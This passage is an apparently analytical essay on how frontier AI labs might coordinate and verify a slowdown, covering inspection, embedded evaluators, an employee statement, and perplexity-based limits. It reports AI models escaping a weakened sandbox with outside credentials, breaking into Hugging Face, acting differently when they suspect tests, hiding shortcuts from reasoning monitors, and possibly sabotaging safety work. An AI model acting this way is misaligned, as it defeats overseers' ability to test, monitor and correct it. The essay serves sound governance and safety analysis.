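Even if lawyers approved an agreement, each lab would still need to know that the others had stopped. A big training run is hard to hide completely because it uses many chips, often for weeks. But labs use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and run experiments, and much of the work in reinforcement learning is the model producing outputs, just as it does for customers. So an inspector who sees only that the chips are in use can't tell whether the lab is training.

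Inspectors would therefore need records of what the chips computed and a way to test those records. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), cited a finding by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that one can reproduce a model's internal activity exactly if the lab reports enough detail about the computation. An inspector could presumably rerun a sample of the reported work and check whether the results match.

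Inspectors would also have to make sure that the model they tested is the one the lab uses. Alaga and Schuett mention that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders audited differed from the one OpenAI released. They suggest comparing the tested model's answers to secret questions with those of the model in use, or having the computing provider check a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters.

Models that a lab uses only internally are harder still to check. Nolan reported that one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype the company never meant to release, so testing only products would have missed it. Automated AI research would happen internally too, so a pact that covered only public releases could leave the most worrying activity untouched. A lab may also be unable to report what its own models are doing because it doesn't know. According to Mowshowitz,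 OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the Hugging Face break-in.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from the nonprofit METR would have access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

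In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought METR, then called ARC Evals, was the only organization able to act as a mutual auditor. It now has people inside two of the labs that would have to join a pact, which is real progress. To police a pause, though, METR would need to see how each lab is using its chips and be free to warn the other labs, and each lab would have to accept its decision about when to resume. It would need the same access at Google, Meta and SpaceX.

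### What the employees asked for

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026 agreed that these tools did not yet exist. They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but did not say what those tools should be.

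The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, and 1,324 by 2 August. The first-day signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. According to a count that Mowshowitz quoted, they made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's staff, about 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. A larger share of senior people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. SpaceX was missing, which matters if one lab that keeps racing is enough to undermine a slowdown.

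Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. The Decoder reported that the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organize it. According to Axios, Sam Altman said OpenAI helped shape its wording.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, unlike the 2023 open letter, which demanded an immediate pause, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August 2026 to pause at once. Ball, who signed, said the slowdown he had in mind was temporary and would still leave progress much faster than it is today. Schulman went much further in 2024 when he suggested that labs might not train the next model at all. Another signatory, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban, and the word "pace" was vague enough to cover both his view and Ball's.

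### Objections to the statement

The AI Daily Brief listed several early criticisms, including that the signatories were naive about China and that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Dylan Moore of OpenAI signed but warned that the US should not slow down while its competitors advance. The signatories had asked for an international effort partly for this reason, and preparing one doesn't oblige the US to slow down first. This shows they had considered China, but it gives no reason to think China would agree.

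The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the labs should stop by themselves. He argues that the danger is now so great that they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and that if one lab stopped, others would find it easier to follow. If he is right, their situation is closer to a stag hunt, or even to a game in which stopping is best whatever the others do. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced, though he was less confident about this than two weeks earlier.

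Others worried about regulatory capture, in which companies get rules written to suit themselves. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" for this reason. A limit on the largest training runs would burden the leading labs most, so it would be a poor way to hurt small competitors. But it could also keep those labs in the lead, and OpenAI's part in the wording adds to the worry.

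Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would give a few people control of AI. He signed because he thought a mechanism invented in a crisis was sure to be bad. Hammond replied that racing can also concentrate power, if one lab automates its research and gets far ahead of the rest. This seems right, but it only shows that racing and pausing are both dangerous. A pact would still need rules about who can use the strongest models while it is in force.

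Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement badly understated the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, someone would close it immediately, and nobody would write that it "could help create dramatically better commutes". He wanted the signatories to ask for the option to *stop* before automated research ran out of control. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought many people would not have signed a statement that said "stop".

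Mowshowitz is probably right about the signatures, but the vagueness made them less informative. Schulman signed to help create common knowledge, and when people sign an ambiguous sentence, only its weakest meaning becomes common knowledge. Each lab now knows that many people at its rivals want the option to slow down, but not how many of them would use it, or when.

### Who should start

The employees appealed to the government, while Schulman also wanted labs to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily. The government has power the labs lack. Nolan reported that in the two months before the statement, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. But it did this with few rules and little transparency, and restricting access to particular models is very different from pacing the development of all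 of them.

On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California sided with Schulman about the order. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, which the labs would negotiate together and third parties could verify. The legislators did not want this to replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

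Within six weeks, lab employees had asked the government for help and lawmakers had asked the labs to act themselves. The legislators' request is the closest anyone in office has come to what Schulman suggested in 2024. It also raises the antitrust problem, because it would be hard to argue that a framework "mutually agreed" by competitors isn't an agreement, and state legislators can't exempt the labs from federal law.

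## What a slowdown would wait for

When Schulman suggested in 2024 that labs might coordinate a pause, Patel asked, "until what exactly?" Schulman eventually replied, "I don't have a good answer to that." When Patel kept pressing, Schulman gave a partial answer, saying that the labs could deploy their systems if they had coordinated and "felt like we could solve the technical problems around alignment well enough".

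That is a rough exit condition, meaning what labs must show before a slowdown ends, but it rests on a feeling.

Patel had asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI, much the same question in April 2023, just after Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Yudkowsky wanted to use the time to make humans more intelligent, so that the enhanced humans could solve alignment. His answer is clearer than Schulman's, but enhancing people would probably take decades. Schulman wasn't sure labs could keep up a pause for long, so he needed a condition they could meet much sooner.

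### The evidence Schulman named

Patel also asked what evidence would show that a system was aligned. Schulman said he had no generic answer for a model that was a big jump from the last one, but he would want the lab to test it in a simulated deployment and have people attack it (red teaming), under conditions "much more likely to fail" than real use. During training, the lab would run evaluations for misbehavior and sudden jumps in capability. After release, it would monitor the model closely, perhaps with another AI watching for signs of trouble. He wanted to combine these defenses so that monitoring could catch problems if the lab had misjudged the model's character or its resistance to misuse.

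Harsh tests are a sensible idea borrowed from engineering. A crane that lifts twice its rated load in a test will almost certainly lift the rated load in use. But a crane behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, and recent AI models may not. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

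This doesn't show that the model behaved well *because* it suspected a test. To judge that, a lab would also need to know how often the model suspects a test during real work. If it does so in 90 percent of real tasks, its suspicion barely distinguishes tests from real work, and the tests may still be a fair sample of its behavior. If the figure is 5 percent, the tests mostly show how the model behaves when it suspects a test, which it rarely does in real work.

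Anthropic's own results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Help Net Security (November 2026) reported that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, down from 39 percent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models. The lower rate could reflect better conduct or a better ability to detect tests, and a lab can't tell which from the rate alone.

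Monitoring has a similar weakness. Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have reported fewer shortcuts while missing a larger share of them.

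Google's penalty was an accident, and the company says it avoids penalizing what models write in their reasoning. So labs can preserve this kind of monitoring for a while if they are careful. A monitor can also watch a model's actions, such as opening files, which a model can't leave out as easily as a sentence in its reasoning.

These findings matter most for Schulman's hope of having several defenses at once. Suppose three defenses each miss one serious problem in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss only one problem in a thousand. If a single trait of the model makes them all miss the same problems, they still miss one in ten, and a lab that assumes independence underestimates its risk by a factor of a hundred. A model that behaves well when it detects signs of a test and keeps its shortcuts out of its reasoning would get past both the tests and the monitor.

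### Releasing in small steps

Schulman preferred to avoid needing a condition for ending a slowdown. He hoped labs would keep releasing systems a little better than the last, check that each one's safety improved in step with its capability, and slow down if things began to look scary.

His main reason was that a lockdown would lead to a "big buildup in potential energy". Patel had used the phrase first, to describe intelligence that someone would eventually unleash. This is plainly right about a pause in deployment alone. It is also partly right about a pause in training, because researchers would keep finding better methods, as Alaga and Schuett warned.

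Small releases don't necessarily prevent the buildup, however, because labs can train models faster than they release them. Anthropic published a chart in December 2026 that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders can therefore see only modest improvements from one Anthropic release to the next while the company's staff are already working with much stronger models.

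Schulman also expected small steps to be safer, presumably because problems would show up while they were still small. This has sometimes worked, as when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that flattered users and agreed with nearly everything. The company's tests before release had looked good, but it learned about the problem from the public and began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's more alarming failure, the break-in at Hugging Face, happened during testing, so even a very gradual schedule of public releases would not have given warning of it.

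Schulman himself raised the obvious objection, a sudden jump. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at how well OpenAI's models predict text before any later training. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. This is an acceleration, not a single leap, so a defender of small steps could reply that labs should measure steps by capability instead of time. At the new rate, though, a lab would have to release models about seven times as often to keep each step in prediction the same size, leaving about a seventh of the time to study each one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this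 but notes that OpenAI admits it had little test data.

Schulman's requirement that safety keep up with capability is the most demanding part of his case. OpenAI came close to applying it when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but that model failed visibly. When a model passes its safety tests, the lab has to decide whether safety really improved, using the same tests and monitors that are becoming less reliable. The lab therefore faces Patel's question again at every release, even if each step is small. Small steps do make a wrong answer less harmful, which is a good reason to prefer them as long as they stay small.

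### What bought time can do

Each time OpenAI paused in 2026, it knew which holes in its sandboxes it had to fix. No one has a comparable list of fixes for alignment, so a pause to work on alignment only helps if someone makes progress during it.

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, explained where that progress might come from. He described a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can speed up safety research enormously but can't yet overpower the precautions around them. A lab that slows down there gets more of this research done before it has to handle anything more dangerous. If it paused too early, people would have to do the research alone, while waiting too long would mean depending on help from systems nobody could safely use.

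Carlsmith also listed ways this could fail, and more time helps with only some of them. More time lets labs do more of the research and move people and computing power onto it. It helps less with telling good alignment research from research that merely looks good, and it doesn't stop a misaligned model from deliberately doing poor safety work while working well on everything else. Labs would have to spend much of the extra time on ways to check the models' work, because otherwise a longer pause would just produce more results that nobody should trust.

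Unlike a full stop, a slowdown would let labs keep using their models, whose research help makes the time valuable. But if labs used them freely, some of that help would go into building the next model. A useful slowdown would have to allow the models to do safety research and keep them off capability research, although the two often use the same skills and sometimes the same experiments.

### A limit and a milestone

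The most concrete answer to Patel's question came from OpenAI, Schulman's old employer. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers adopt "common limits" on their models. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning. Further limits would follow, presumably each with its own milestone. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

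Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He thinks most AI techniques use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict an enormous amount of data. If that is right, better prediction should give some warning of new abilities before anyone knows what they will be.

To compute perplexity, one shows a model a text it has not seen and notes the probability it gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate", where one of these numbers is the probability of "chocolate" after the first three words. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

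L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^L

L is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI published L for its models on text from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives several of the figures, which convert as follows:

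| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that produced major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

(The last column is a geometric average, e^−L.) The differences look small for what they represent. At the pace Cotra and colleagues measured for 2026, a lab would take about five or six months to get from 0.76 to Pachocki's next window, compared with around three years at the earlier pace.

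This measure depends much less than Schulman's tests on whether a model suspects it is being evaluated, because a raw model only predicts the next token. Pachocki expects models in the next window to be more aware of evaluation and today's alignment checks to work less well. He wants labs to agree in advance on how they will test such models and attack one another's arguments that the models are safe.

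OpenAI's leaders gave a different reason for limits eight days later. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Solving alignment would have been enough for Schulman in 2024, but on this view it would not end the slowdown by itself. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew and as people became more capable, which slightly resembles Yudkowsky's position.

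According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they also favored perplexity as a yardstick. It suits their purpose less well than Pachocki's. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, so AI passed people on this measure years ago. A limit on intelligence relative to people would need a different measure.

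### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, took this to mean that such a limit would not work. Kaplan's wording is milder. He wrote that a complete system for pacing would need to make up for the drawbacks.

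One problem is that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. For example, suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, with the logarithms in the formula adding up to −1,140 for both. If one model splits the passage into 1,500 tokens and the other into 2,000, their log-perplexities are 0.76 and 0.57. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard, and they are right, since one can divide by the number of characters instead. It is harder to agree on a test text, which an outside evaluator would probably have to keep secret so that labs couldn't train on it.

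Kaplan's objection that loss misses the gains from later training is harder to answer. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz sees little change in OpenAI's loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap on loss during those years would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress.

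Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (the 95 percent interval runs from 35 to 75 percent). If closed models behave similarly, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether they do, especially if a cap forced labs to put all their effort into other methods.

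Kaplan expects labs to do this, because a cap on pre-training would give them a strong incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. This objection is particularly awkward for supporters of Schulman's original suggestion. In 2024 he wanted labs to be careful about training models on long sequences of actions with tools, and a cap on perplexity alone would encourage more of that training.

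Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Labs usually want a good score on a test, but under a cap they would want a bad one. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a lab could surely raise its perplexity while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thought most other measures would be even easier to game.

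Some alternatives don't require measuring capability. Stein-Perlman prefers limits on computing power, or compulsory delays before deployment. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so limits on computing power would have to be lower than many people assume. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted its own delay of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and has put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anyone can check whether 14 days have passed, but a waiting period ends on schedule even if the lab has learned nothing.

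Most of this argument has been about Pachocki's limit, but Patel asked about the milestone. Stein-Perlman is also pessimistic about that. He thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. "A successor" to today's monitors is too vague to settle a dispute between a lab that wants to continue and one that doesn't.

Labs could make this condition more precise by testing the monitors on models with known faults. Anthropic researchers tried something like this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to find it. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. An agreement could require outside teams to find a set share of such planted faults before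 anyone crossed the next limit. Planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. A method that works on one generation of models may also fail on the next, so labs would have to repeat the test at every limit. They could still agree on the required share before the pause began.
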